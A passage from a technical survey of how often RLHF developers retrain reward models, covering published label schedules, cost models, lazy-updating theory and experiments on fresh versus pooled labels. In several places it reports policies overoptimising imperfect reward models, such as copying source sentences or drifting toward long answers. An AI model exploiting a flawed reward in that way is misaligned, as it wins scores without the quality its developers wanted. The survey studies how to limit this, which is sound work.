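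Online labels helped with summaries but not with style. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs very little data, and their offline policies did about equally well with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels. The policies' distance from their starting point may also have mattered. The team adjusted the KL penalty to hold the style policies at 6 or 10 nats, where much of the text was probably still similar to the first reward model's training data. If distance did matter, developers can skip the later rounds when a policy needs only a small change.

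Retraining the project's reward model 19 times on fresh labels could not remove a bias in the labelling itself. The final policies copied whole sentences from the source, 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. Labellers liked this, probably because a copied sentence is quick to check for accuracy. They preferred the Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time, which the researchers found worrying.

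The researchers partly blamed online collection. By the time they identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. The software was also complicated, because a bug in labelling, reward fitting or policy training would stop all three, and the team often had to switch to offline runs to find the fault.

Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches as the middle ground, with the reward model kept fixed while the policy trains against it. Each batch could then take far longer to arrive without holding up a running system. They cited a 2016 study by Li and colleagues in which online and batched training performed similarly in simulation on a simple dialogue task. Ziegler and colleagues did not test batches themselves, so their recommendation rested mainly on convenience.

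### The move to large batches

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed that advice in OpenAI's next summarisation project. They sent large batches of summary pairs to labellers and retrained on all the labels collected so far. The released breakdown of the data shows four generations of reward model:

| Generation | New labels | Total labels | New labels that include a summary from an RL-trained policy |
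|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0 |
| 2 | 31,124 | 41,914 | 0 |
| 3 | 5,231 | 47,145 | 2,599 |
| 4 | 17,564 | 64,709 | 12,081 |

The largest batch is six times the size of the smallest. The team had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample from and thought a simpler approach could probably have matched its results. It collected almost two thirds of the labels before collecting any that involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In the final set, such policies appear in only 23 per cent of the labels. Some of the other labels compare best-of-n selections, which are also optimised against a reward model, though only mildly.

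The final policies trained for a million responses against a single fixed reward model, ten times the average interval in Ziegler and colleagues' run. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still. Large, infrequent batches of labels are evidently compatible with good summaries. The results don't establish whether they are better than frequent small ones, because the project also had larger models, a supervised starting policy and much closer supervision of its labellers. Comparing the four generations can't isolate the effect of fresh labels either, since the later ones also had better training settings and cleaner data.

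OpenAI then applied the same approach to general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model's training set covered 33,207 prompts. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the set contains between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The number of independent labels is smaller because pairs from the same ranking are closely related. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted.

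InstructGPT's method allowed for repeated rounds of reward model retraining, but most of the comparisons came from supervised policies and only some from policies trained with PPO. InstructGPT is weak evidence for frequent retraining because it improved on GPT-3 mainly with labels on text generated before reinforcement learning began.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) retrained their reward models because the models became less reliable as scores rose. The models also became less calibrated, meaning that differences in score matched people's actual choices less closely. The helpfulness model was well calibrated on data like its training data.

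A reward model can be less accurate on responses from a better policy, partly because its training data contained few very good responses, and partly because two very good responses have similar scores and are hard to tell apart. Fresh labels from the better policy can make up for the missing data, but the comparisons stay difficult. Even the final reward model, trained on everything, predicted people's choices correctly on 74 per cent of pairs from the initial model, 70 per cent from an improved version, and 67 per cent from the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

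Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar pattern among people. Researchers agreed with each other on about 80 per cent of the easiest comparisons but only about 65 per cent of the hardest, which paired two summaries from the same trained policy. About half of the labels in their last batch were for comparisons of this kind. Labels from later rounds thus cover text closer to what the policy now writes, but they are noisier. A developer who plans the same number of labels for each round may gain less accuracy from the later ones.

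Bai and colleagues also estimated how long a policy can train against one reward model before the scores become unreliable. They divided their labels in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against the first model and scored it with the second. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave higher scores. This test needs no new labels, but it misses any error that both models share, so 150,000 is probably too high.

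The team collected labels on its latest policies and retrained on old and new labels together, roughly once a week for about five weeks. Since reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, the team deployed several versions at once to keep the data diverse. This phase produced 22,000 labels, or about 4,400 a week, all on helpfulness. The team had already collected 140,000 labels on helpfulness and harmlessness combined.

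Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to earlier ones, but the new models also had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings. To control for this, the researchers compared two policies trained with identical settings and about 44,000 labels each. The first used only labels on responses from the initial model. The second used labels split evenly between responses from the initial model, best-of-n selections from that model (usually the best of 16) and responses from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

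This is the best evidence from these projects that a fixed number of labels is more useful when some of them are fresh. It doesn't show that weekly updates are the right frequency. Only a third of the second policy's labels came from the weekly phase, and another third came from best-of-n selections that needed just one earlier reward model, so a single refresh might have produced most of the gain. The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and the researchers thought the quality of the crowdworkers' labels had probably improved, which would make newer labels more useful regardless of which policy's outputs they compared.

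### Two rounds with an embodied agent

DeepMind tried repeated rounds of retraining outside text. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that follows spoken-style instructions in a simulated playroom. Two five-minute sessions are hard to compare, so annotators watched one recording at a time and marked moments where the agent moved towards its goal or away from it. The reward model learned to score moments after a positive mark higher than those before it, and moments after a negative mark lower.

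For most of the project, the team used a single round, with 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 episodes. It tested a second round on one task, building a tower. The first round used 55,000 episodes with an agent trained by imitation. The second added 66,000 episodes with the agent the first round produced, and the team trained a new reward model on both sets. The agent improved after each round and outscored people after the second.

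The team called this a proof of concept. The reward model had more than twice as much data by the second round, so the experiment can't separate the value of fresh episodes from that of more episodes. Abramson and colleagues still thought further rounds were unavoidable, because they believed a reward model gives useful judgements only near the current policy. They left open how much data each round needs and how best to alternate training with collection.

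### The schedules side by side

The units differ from row to row, so the label counts are only roughly comparable.

| Project | Policy samples or prompts | Reward models | Labels per round | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 50 million timesteps per game | Continuous training | 500 at the start, then a falling rate | 5,500 per game |
| Ziegler and colleagues, online summaries | 2 million responses | 20 | An initial set, then evenly spaced additions | Up to 60,000 choices among four |
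| Stiennon and colleagues | 1 million responses per final run | 4 generations | 5,231 to 31,124 | 64,709 |
| InstructGPT | 31,144 prompts | Not stated | Not stated | Rankings for 33,207 prompts |
| Bai and colleagues | 506,000 prompts | About 5 in the weekly phase | About 4,400 a week | 162,000, including 22,000 from the weekly phase |
| Abramson and colleagues, tower task | Not stated | 2 | 55,000, then 66,000 episodes | 121,000 episodes |

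The number of reward models fell from 20 in one run to about four or five in a project, while the number of labels held steady or grew. Retraining less often saved these teams engineering effort and gave them better control over quality, but it can't have saved them labels. In all the tests that held the number of labels roughly constant, fresh labels did better on the harder tasks. But each test compared some refreshing with none, rather than, say, four rounds with 20.

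### Why rounds last weeks

Finding and training labellers takes time. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested candidates on how well they agreed with researchers, whether they recognised sensitive content and how they answered delicate requests. Stiennon and colleagues paid new labellers to practise on a shared set of summaries and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. A developer can't easily assemble such a team for an afternoon and call it back a few days later, once the policy has trained. Regular rounds give labellers steady work, and the developer can train on one batch while they label the next. However, the labels may then be for outputs from a policy that is already one version old.

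Labelling instructions also change during a project. The InstructGPT team revised its instructions when labellers found them confusing, and as the researchers better understood what they wanted to measure. Between batches, a team can explain the change, answer questions and check that everyone has understood. If the instructions changed in the middle of an online run, the reward model would learn from labels made under both the old and new versions while the policy was already training on its output.

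Checking a labeller's quality requires a minimum number of judgements. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, 10 to 20 per cent of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool so that the team could measure agreement. If a labeller judges 300 pairs a week, 45 of them shared, and agrees with colleagues on 70 per cent of the shared pairs, the margin of error after one week is about 13 percentage points. That is small enough to identify someone who is close to guessing, but too large to separate an average labeller from a good one. After four weeks, the margin is about 7 points. An online system that retrains every few hours has to use labels long before there is enough data to assess the labellers.

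Labellers' standards may also shift as they gain experience or as new people join. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare summaries from a supervised model with human-written ones in most batches. A change in how often labellers preferred one to the other would have suggested a shift, but the rate stayed roughly constant. In the third batch, 438 of the 5,231 labels were of this type, which gives a margin of error of just under five percentage points, whereas a batch of 50 labels would be too small for such a check.

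Even online collection involves delay. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with their labelling company so that its workers never ran out of work. The policy kept changing while those requests waited, so the labelled responses came from a slightly earlier policy. Faster retraining is of little use if the labels arrive late.

A suitable interval is long enough to recruit, instruct and check labellers, and short enough that the policy's outputs are still close to the labelled text. This need not be exactly a week. In-house labellers with an established task can work in shorter rounds, while the first round of a new task with specialist labellers may take a month.

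### Since 2022

Meta continued the periodic approach with its Llama models. The Llama 2 report of 2023 describes weekly batches of human preferences, more than a million comparisons in all, and five successive versions of the chat model. Meta collected new preferences on the latest version before each round of tuning, because the reward model's accuracy could otherwise fall quickly. The Llama 3 report of 2024 describes six rounds, each with new preference labels. Llama 3 was trained on preferences with DPO instead of PPO, but Meta still used a reward model to select good responses. In both cases, successive versions differ in more than how recent their labels are, so their improvement doesn't show how much a round of retraining helped.

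Current practice is harder to establish. Lambert describes weekly deliveries, which suggests that suppliers still work on much the same schedule as in 2022. But the mix of human and machine labels is undisclosed, and machine labels arrive within hours and need no recruitment. A laboratory could run many rounds and use human labels in only a few, so even a published number of rounds would not show how often people judged the current policy.

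## How many rounds of labelling are worth paying for

Gao and colleagues extended their scaling law from one round to several. With the extension, a developer can roughly estimate the value of each extra round and compare it with the cost. Gao and colleagues left testing to future work, so the extension is more useful for comparing plans than for forecasting results.

### From one round to several

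Let d be the total distance the policy moves, measured as the square root of KL divergence. In a single round, the gain in true quality is d(α − β ln d), which rises to a peak and then falls as d grows. If the developer splits the same distance into k equal rounds, collecting fresh labels and fitting a new reward model before each one, every round begins at the start of the curve, where the scores are still reliable.

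```
gain per round = (d/k) · (α − β · ln(d/k))

total gain     = k · (d/k) · (α − β · ln(d/k))
               = d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k)
```

Retraining therefore adds βd · ln k to the single-round result. The table uses the same invented constants as before, α = 1 and β = 0.3, for a policy that moves a distance of 20, or 400 nats.

| Rounds k | Distance per round | Total gain | Added by the last doubling | Added per extra round |
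|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 10 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 18.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, but needs twice as many extra rounds as the doubling before it.

The table overstates the benefit of the second round because the single round used for comparison runs to a distance of 20, far past its peak. A developer who noticed would have stopped at about 10.3, with a gain of 3.1. Compared with that, the second round adds 3.1 instead of 4.2.

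Dividing a given distance into equal rounds gains the most, because the end of a long round adds less than the beginning of a short one. Two rounds of 10 gain 6.2, while a round of 15 followed by a round of 5 gains 5.4.

Returns diminish here only because the total distance is fixed. If every round ran to its own peak, each would add 3.1. Four rounds would gain 12.4 over a total distance of 41, and under the law there would be no reason to stop adding rounds. In practice, moving further takes more training steps and so more computation, and a policy that has moved a long way tends to give less varied answers.

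### Where the law breaks down

α and β probably change from round to round, although the extension assumes they stay the same. As a policy improves, its answers become more alike in quality, but labelling and fitting errors may not shrink as much. If the variance of quality starts out equal to that of the noise and then halves, the real share of each apparent gain falls from a half to a third, which amounts to a lower α. Anthropic's reward models were less accurate on responses from better policies. In the four-round example, if α fell by 10 per cent from each round to the next, the total gain would drop from 10.3 to 7.5. Wolf and colleagues' gains levelled off after about three rounds, which is also consistent with worsening coefficients. Reusing old labels works against this decline, since each new reward model then has more data than the last.

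The other assumption is that the distances the policy moves in each round can be added together. Gao and colleagues based it on single training runs, in which the distance grew steadily. But a new reward model may send the policy in a new direction, especially if it corrects mistakes that the previous one rewarded. Four moves of 5 units in a straight line end 20 units from the start. If each move is at right angles to all the others, they end only 10 units away, with a KL divergence of 100 nats instead of 400. A developer who tracks only the KL divergence from the starting policy would then underestimate how far the policy has travelled.

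The law must also fail when rounds become very short. It predicts an average gain of α − β ln(d/k) per unit of distance, which grows without limit as k increases, but the gain is limited even with a perfect reward model. If true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the limit is √2, or about 1.41, per unit of distance. With the example's constants, the predicted gain exceeds this limit once a round covers less than 0.25 units, which means more than 80 rounds. The law probably becomes unreliable well before that. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down below some minimum distance but did not know what the minimum was.

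### Comparing a round with its price

A simple cost model, meant as an illustration, uses the law to estimate how many rounds are worth paying for. The hardest input to estimate is the value of better answers. Let v be the dollar value of one unit of true quality, c the price of a label, B the number of labels per round, and F the fixed cost of a round, including computation.

```
net value = v · d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k) − k · (c·B + F)

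derivative with respect to k:   v·β·d / k − (c·B + F) = 0

k* = v·β·d / (c·B + F)
```

The second derivative is −vβd/k², which is negative, so k* is a maximum. Another round is worth paying for if its expected improvement is worth more than its labels and overhead cost.

Gao and colleagues scaled their gold scores to a variance of 1, so a unit of quality is one standard deviation. Suppose the developer would pay $3,000 for a unit. As in the small budget at the start, each round uses 2,000 labels at $1.30 each and has a fixed cost of $2,000, for a total of $4,600. With β = 0.3 and d = 20, k* is 18,000 / 4,600, or 3.9. Moving from three rounds to four adds about $5,200 of value, which is more than the round costs. A fifth round would add only $4,000, which is less than it costs.

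Running three or five rounds instead of four would leave the developer only about $600 worse off. Larger errors cost more, especially when there are too few rounds. The loss is $3,300 with two rounds and $1,900 with six.

At the optimum in this model, the developer spends k*(cB + F) = vβd, or $18,000, whatever a round costs. If the price of a round halves, the best plan has twice as many rounds and, with the same batch size, twice as many labels, so the developer gets higher quality for the same money.

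The result is very sensitive to the distance the policy has to move, as the middle columns of the table show.

| Value of one unit of quality | k* at d = 20, batches of 2,000 | k* at d = 5, batches of 2,000 | k* at d = 20, fixed total of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| $3,000 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 9 |
| $10,000 | 13.0 | 3.3 | 30 |

At a distance of 5, or 25 nats, a policy gains 2.6 units in one round of labelling and 3.6 in two. If each unit is worth $3,000, the second round adds about $3,100 in value, which is less than its $4,600 cost. This fits the results on the style tasks in Ziegler and colleagues' paper, where the policies moved only 6 or 10 nats and online labels made no real difference.

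### When the number of labels is fixed

If a developer has already bought N labels, or has a fixed budget for them, the labels cost the same however many rounds they cover. Only the overhead F then limits the number of rounds:

```
net value = v · d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k) − N·c − k·F

k* = v·β·d / F
```

With the same figures, k* rises from 3.9 to 9. The formula doesn't include the total number of labels, N, so it gives nine rounds for 900 labels as well as for 100,000. Nine rounds of 100 labels would be useless if a reward model needs hundreds or thousands of comparisons before it beats chance.

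Each batch must also be large enough for α and β to stay roughly constant. If the smallest useful batch is B_min, the number of rounds k can't exceed N / B_min, where N is the total number of labels. With 10,000 labels and the minimum of 2,000 that Gao and colleagues observed, the limit is five rounds. If newer models can learn from batches of 600, the limit rises to 16, and overhead again becomes the tighter limit. Later batches can be smaller if the new reward model also trains on the old labels, so the size of the first batch matters most.

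Above the minimum, splitting a batch reduces accuracy only slightly. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, the number of labels, M, enters through √(ln M), which falls by only 9 per cent when M drops from 10,000 to 2,000. A developer who divides 10,000 labels into five batches therefore loses a little accuracy in each round but can retrain the reward model four times. The formula is based on responses written by one fixed policy, so applying it to later rounds is an extrapolation.

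### Updating when there is enough new information

Learning theorists have studied how rarely an algorithm can update and still do almost as well as one that updates after every observation. They call this limited adaptivity. Some methods update after each batch of data, with the batch size fixed in advance. Others, known as rare switching or lazy updating, update only when the data collected since the last update contains enough new information.

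The usual analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of q known features of a response, such as length or politeness, and that people choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. Learning the reward then means estimating q weights. A comparison helps estimate only the weights of features on which the two responses differ. For example, a hundred comparisons between answers that differ only in length help a lot in estimating the weight on length, but don't help estimate the weight on politeness.

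The algorithm keeps track of this information in a matrix:

```
V = λI + Σ x_i · x_iᵀ,    x_i = φ(y1) − φ(y2)
```

φ(y) is the list of feature values of response y, x_i is the difference between the two lists in comparison i, and λI is a small starting term. The determinant of V measures how much information the comparisons contain across all the features together. The range of plausible weights has a volume roughly proportional to 1/√(det V), so doubling the determinant shrinks that volume by about 30 per cent.

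Lazy updating waits until the determinant has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last update. If no difference vector is longer than L, the number of updates over n comparisons is at most

```
( q / ln(1 + C) ) · ln( 1 + n·L² / (λ·q) )
```

The bound follows from how fast the determinant can grow. Each comparison adds at most L² to the sum of the matrix's q eigenvalues. The determinant is the product of these eigenvalues, and for a given sum it is largest when they are all equal, so after n comparisons it is at most (λ + nL²/q)^q. It starts at λ^q, so it can grow by a factor of 1 + C only a limited number of times.

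Take 10 features, 10,000 comparisons, C = 1, L = 1 and λ close to 1:

```
(10 / 0.693) · ln(1 + 10,000/10) = 14.43 · 6.91 ≈ 100
```

With 10,000 comparisons, an algorithm that updates only when the determinant doubles needs at most about 100 updates, instead of one per comparison. Waiting for a tenfold increase lowers that limit to 30. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit for the doubling rule rises only to 133.

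Updates are most frequent early on. If the comparisons cover all 10 features evenly, the algorithm updates after almost every comparison at first. After 1,000 comparisons, the next update comes about 70 comparisons later, and after 10,000, about 720 later. Christiano and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues also concentrated labelling near the beginning, although they fixed their schedules in advance.

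### What the theorems guarantee

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied lazy updating to preference labels. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a random set of weights near the current estimate, with more variation where the estimate is uncertain.
2. It trains a policy on the resulting reward, and stores a response from this policy together with one from a fixed comparison policy.
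3. It repeats these steps, without asking for any labels, until the determinant has grown by the required factor.
4. It selects the most informative of the stored pairs, has people label them all at once, and updates the reward estimate and the comparison policy.

The determinant depends on which responses the algorithm compares, not on which ones people prefer, so the algorithm can decide when to update before anyone labels the new pairs.

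Schlaginhaufen and colleagues proved an upper limit on the algorithm's regret, the total shortfall of its policies compared with the best possible policy. Updating lazily instead of after every comparison raises this limit by a factor of about √(1 + C), which is 1.4 when C = 1 and 3.2 when C = 9. A developer can accept this weaker guarantee in exchange for fewer interruptions.

Lazy updating reduces the number of reward model updates but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels. An earlier result shows that, in the worst case, keeping regret growth to the square root of the run's length requires a number of labels proportional to that length. In easier cases, step 4 can still reduce the number of labels because it stops selecting pairs once the chosen ones contain as much information as labelling every stored pair once would provide.

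The researchers tested the algorithm on Cartpole, a simulation in which a cart has to balance a pole. A program used the true reward to generate the preference labels, and each method ran ten times. Policies trained with and without lazy updates did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. The version that also selected informative pairs did best and used far fewer labels.

Fixed batches have similar guarantees. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed a method that collects a batch, refits the reward model, computes a new policy and repeats. To come within an error ε of the best policy, apart from constants, it needs

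```
labels per round = q / (γ²·ε²)
rounds T:          T ≥ q · ln T
```

The constant γ depends on how large the reward weights can be. The target is quality minus a KL penalty, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The theorem guarantees that at least one of the T policies is good enough, but the developer has to find it with a validation set.

For 10 features, the condition gives about 36 rounds. In this model, the number of rounds depends on how complicated people's preferences are, not on the permitted error ε. Knowing those preferences twice as precisely, by halving ε, requires four times as many labels per round.

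The label counts are too high to use for planning. If the weight vector has length at most 1, γ is about 0.2. Reaching an error of 0.1 then takes roughly 26,000 labels a round, or more than 900,000 over 36 rounds, without including the omitted constants. Theorems of this kind cover the worst case, and most real problems are easier.

### Why language models are harder

The most obvious difficulty is the number of features. Many language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters represent a response with 4,096 numbers in their final layer. With 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons, the determinant rule allows about 7,300 updates, which is hardly better than updating after every comparison. People's judgements may depend on far fewer features, but the developer doesn't know in advance which ones.

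The theory also treats the features as known and fixed, but refitting a reward model usually changes the whole network, including the features. The old matrix V then no longer describes what the reward model has learned.

A more basic difference is why retraining helps. In the linear theory, the model can represent the true reward exactly, so old labels remain valid and can only be too few or too narrow. A language model's reward model may be unable to do this, so training it on labels for short answers can make its scores for long ones wrong, as in the earlier example of answer length. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' determinant would reflect the new information in the new answers, but the proofs don't cover a reward model of the wrong form. A language model could therefore need more rounds than the theory suggests, even if its preferences involve few features.

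Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also assume a procedure that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward, and their algorithm runs it for every stored pair of responses. In the worked example, that would mean training 10,000 policies to save 9,900 reward model updates, which is feasible for Cartpole but not for a large language model. They list reducing the number of policy optimisations as an open problem.

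Finally, there may be no single reward to learn. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) points out that groups of people can have circular preferences. One majority may prefer answer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than itself. More rounds of labels for a Bradley-Terry reward model would not resolve the conflict, and small errors in the model would decide which answer the policy favours.

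Swamy and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the reward model. The policy produces several responses, a judge compares them with each other, and each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They proved that the average of the resulting policies approaches one that no alternative beats more than half the time. With standard algorithms, halving the remaining gap takes four times as many policy updates. This is practical when a model does the judging, but with human judges every policy update would need new labels. A judge model trained on old human labels can also go out of date, just as a reward model can.

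### Experiments with a few fresh rounds

Xiong and colleagues also compared old and fresh labels on a language model with 3 billion parameters. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, labelled the responses in place of people. They trained one policy offline, using DPO on 77,000 labelled pairs. They started another policy with 25,000 of those pairs and added 52,000 new ones in three rounds of about 17,000, so both policies used the same number of labels.

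Three large rounds of labelling were clearly better than one fixed dataset. The policy with fresh labels reached a gold score of 2.67, against 2.15 for the offline policy. On prompts from a different dataset, the scores were 2.46 and 1.71. With GPT-4 as the judge on 100 prompts, the policy with fresh labels won 42 comparisons, lost 13 and tied 45. Its answers grew from an average of 161 tokens in the first round to 263 in the third, which may explain part of the improvement between rounds. Length explains less of the advantage over the offline policy, whose answers averaged 241 tokens.

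A third policy achieved 2.59 without any fresh labels. The researchers fitted an ordinary reward model to the offline data and used it to label the policy's new responses over several steps. This closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the offline policy and the one with fresh labels. So much of the apparent benefit of fresh labels seems to come from training on the policy's own current responses, whatever the source of the labels.

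That makes the first extra rounds look less valuable than a comparison with offline DPO suggests. PPO already trains on the policy's current responses, so a developer who uses it gets part of this benefit before buying a second batch of labels. But the experiment used a moderately strong KL penalty, which probably kept the fixed reward model usable. Xiong and colleagues considered machine labels from a fixed reward model a second choice, because the model becomes less reliable as the policy moves further from its starting point.

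In a larger test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, again with UltraRM as the labeller. It overtook the offline DPO model in the second round. After the third, it won 30 per cent of comparisons with a version of GPT-4, but only 24 per cent when the benchmark corrected for answer length. The researchers suspect that UltraRM favours long answers. If so, the policy may learn more of that bias with each additional round.

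In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a single fresh round on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that they had first trained with DPO on 10,000 offline pairs. In the fresh round, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the ranking model PairRM paired the best with the worst.

| Preference training | Win rate on chat benchmark | Average on knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
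| None | 8.8 | 54.67 |
| 10,000 offline pairs | 12.7 | 55.31 |
| 100,000 offline pairs | 14.9 | 55.96 |
| 10,000 offline, then 1,000 online | 12.7 | 55.32 |
| 10,000 offline, then 5,000 online | 13.4 | 55.31 |
| 10,000 offline, then 10,000 online | 14.6 | 55.32 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that online training can be much more sample-efficient for chat. On the chat benchmark, 10,000 online pairs did about as well as 100,000 offline pairs. The online policy had also used 10,000 offline pairs, so it used a fifth as many pairs in total. Online pairs did not improve knowledge and reasoning, perhaps because a policy can't learn new facts from its own answers.

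The comparison is weak evidence about human labels, because people judged only about two thirds of the offline mixture and none of the online pairs. Versions of GPT-4 judged the rest of the mixture, and PairRM judged the online pairs. People would also have to do more work for each online pair, because finding the best and worst of five responses can take six pairwise comparisons. Labelling 10,000 online pairs would then need up to 60,000 human judgements, unless ranking five answers together is much quicker than comparing them two at a time. The benchmark has only 500 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and even the improvement from 12.7 to 14.6 could be partly chance.

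### Retraining when measurements call for it

A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to how a particular run is going. A developer can instead retrain the reward model when some measurement passes a limit, as lazy updating does with the determinant.

KL divergence is the cheapest measurement, because the developer can estimate it from the policy's own responses without buying any labels. The developer should measure it from the policy that wrote the most recently labelled responses, rather than from the starting policy, which the usual KL penalty uses. If the single-round law holds, retraining at half the peak distance is a sensible rule. Two such rounds cover the same distance as one round that runs to its peak, but gain 69 per cent more, whatever the values of α and β. Distance is the square root of KL divergence, so half the peak distance corresponds to a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak.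 In the example, the developer would retrain at about 27 nats instead of 106.

The peak is hard to locate, and a limit that works for one training method may be wrong for another. Gao and colleagues also point out that some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either the reward model's score or true quality, while small, targeted changes can alter behaviour a lot. A KL limit can therefore lead to retraining too early or too late.

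Checking the reward model against fresh labels on the current policy's responses gives more direct evidence of whether another round is needed. A weekly check of 100 pairs costs $130, so avoiding one unnecessary $4,600 round would pay for 35 checks.

With 100 pairs and agreement of about 70 per cent, the margin of error is nine percentage points, so a single check can detect only a large fall in agreement. Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, ten checks have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one. When agreement appears to have fallen, the developer can buy another 300 labels before committing to a full round.

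Agreement between the reward model and labellers may also fall because better answers are harder to rank, which retraining won't change. To tell the difference, the developer can have a second person label the same pairs. If people agree with each other as often as before but the reward model matches their labels less often, the reward model is probably out of date. If both rates fall, harder comparisons are a likely explanation, and better instructions or more labels per pair may help more than another round.

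The determinant rule also needs no labels, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested it on Cartpole, which has few features. For a language model, a developer would first have to reduce thousands of features to a manageable number, or the rule would trigger updates almost constantly. Another option is to compare two reward models fitted to separate halves of the labels, as Anthropic did.

These measurements work best when the cheapest come first. A developer can track KL divergence and the disagreement between reward models continuously, buy a small set of labels as a check when either passes its limit, and pay for a full batch only if the check confirms the problem. This requires labellers who are available at short notice. If a vendor instead delivers labels every week under a contract signed in advance, the developer has already paid for them, and the measurements mainly help decide which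 version of the policy should generate the next set of responses.

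## What to carry over from one round to the next

By the second round, a developer has a set of old labels, an old reward model and a partly trained policy. The developer can train the new reward model on all the labels so far, a selection of them, or only the new batch, and can use its scores alone or combine them with an older model's. Policy training can continue from the latest version or restart from the starting policy. None of these choices requires more labels, but together they affect how much a new batch improves the policy.

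Wolf and colleagues compared the options in simulation. Each of the four rounds added 1,000 labels on instructions from AlpacaFarm, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. They tested the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps of policy training. The previous round's policy always wrote the responses for the new batch, and each new reward model started from the same pretrained model, not from its predecessor.

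### Old labels

To isolate the effect of old labels, the researchers restarted the policy every round and used only the newest reward model's scores. These were the results in the fourth round:

| Strategy | Labels used for the fourth reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all batches | 4,000 | Highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Sample from all batches | 1,000 | Slightly better than the newest batch alone |
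| Newest batch alone | 1,000 | Much better than the first round |

Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the fourth-round policies stayed above zero under all three strategies. Pooling was already ahead in the second round. Ensuring that a sample covered each prompt exactly once helped only a little.

The runs that used only the newest batch give the clearest evidence that fresh labels help. The first and fourth reward models each trained on 1,000 labels, and the policies trained against them started from the same policy and trained for the same number of steps. The main difference was which policy had written the labelled responses, and the fourth-round policy held up much better. These runs used only four random seeds instead of the usual eight, but sampling, which also used 1,000 labels per reward model, gave similar results.

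The developer still has to pay for all 4,000 labels, because the earlier batches were needed to train the policy that wrote the responses in the last one. The four pooled rounds should therefore be compared with a single round that uses 4,000 labels on the starting policy's responses, but Wolf and colleagues don't report such a run in their main results or appendices. That run would show whether the same labels are worth more when spread over several policies or whether the three extra rounds were unnecessary.

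Part of pooling's advantage could come from simply having more labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* notes that more labels can reduce overoptimisation even within one round. Under Aouad and colleagues' √(ln M) formula, going from 1,000 labels to 2,000 adds 0.13b, the third thousand adds 0.07b, and the fourth adds 0.05b. Each additional batch would therefore help less than the one before, even if every label came from the starting policy.

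The missing run, a single round with eight seeds, would have cost only about $265, for roughly 106 GPU hours at $2.50 an hour. Each seed took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU for all four rounds, plus 18 hours for scoring with the gold model.

Pooling makes each reward model slower to fit. With R batches of n labels, the reward models process n · R(R + 1)/2 labels in total, compared with n · R if each uses only its own batch. For four batches of 1,000, that is 10,000 labels instead of 4,000, and for 20 batches it is 210,000 instead of 20,000. When the labels come from humans, the extra computation is rarely a reason to discard them, since the whole 35-hour run costs about $88 in computation, while 4,000 human labels at $1.30 each cost $5,200.

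### Pooled labels in a deployed chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team pooled all the human preference labels collected so far to retrain a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then tested each version of the reward model on every batch of labels. The table gives each version's accuracy on replies in recorded conversations from late 2024.

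| Newest batch in the training data | Accuracy on September batch | Accuracy on newest batch | Accuracy on following batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 72.5% | 57.2% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% |
| November | 73.2% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 74.2% | – |

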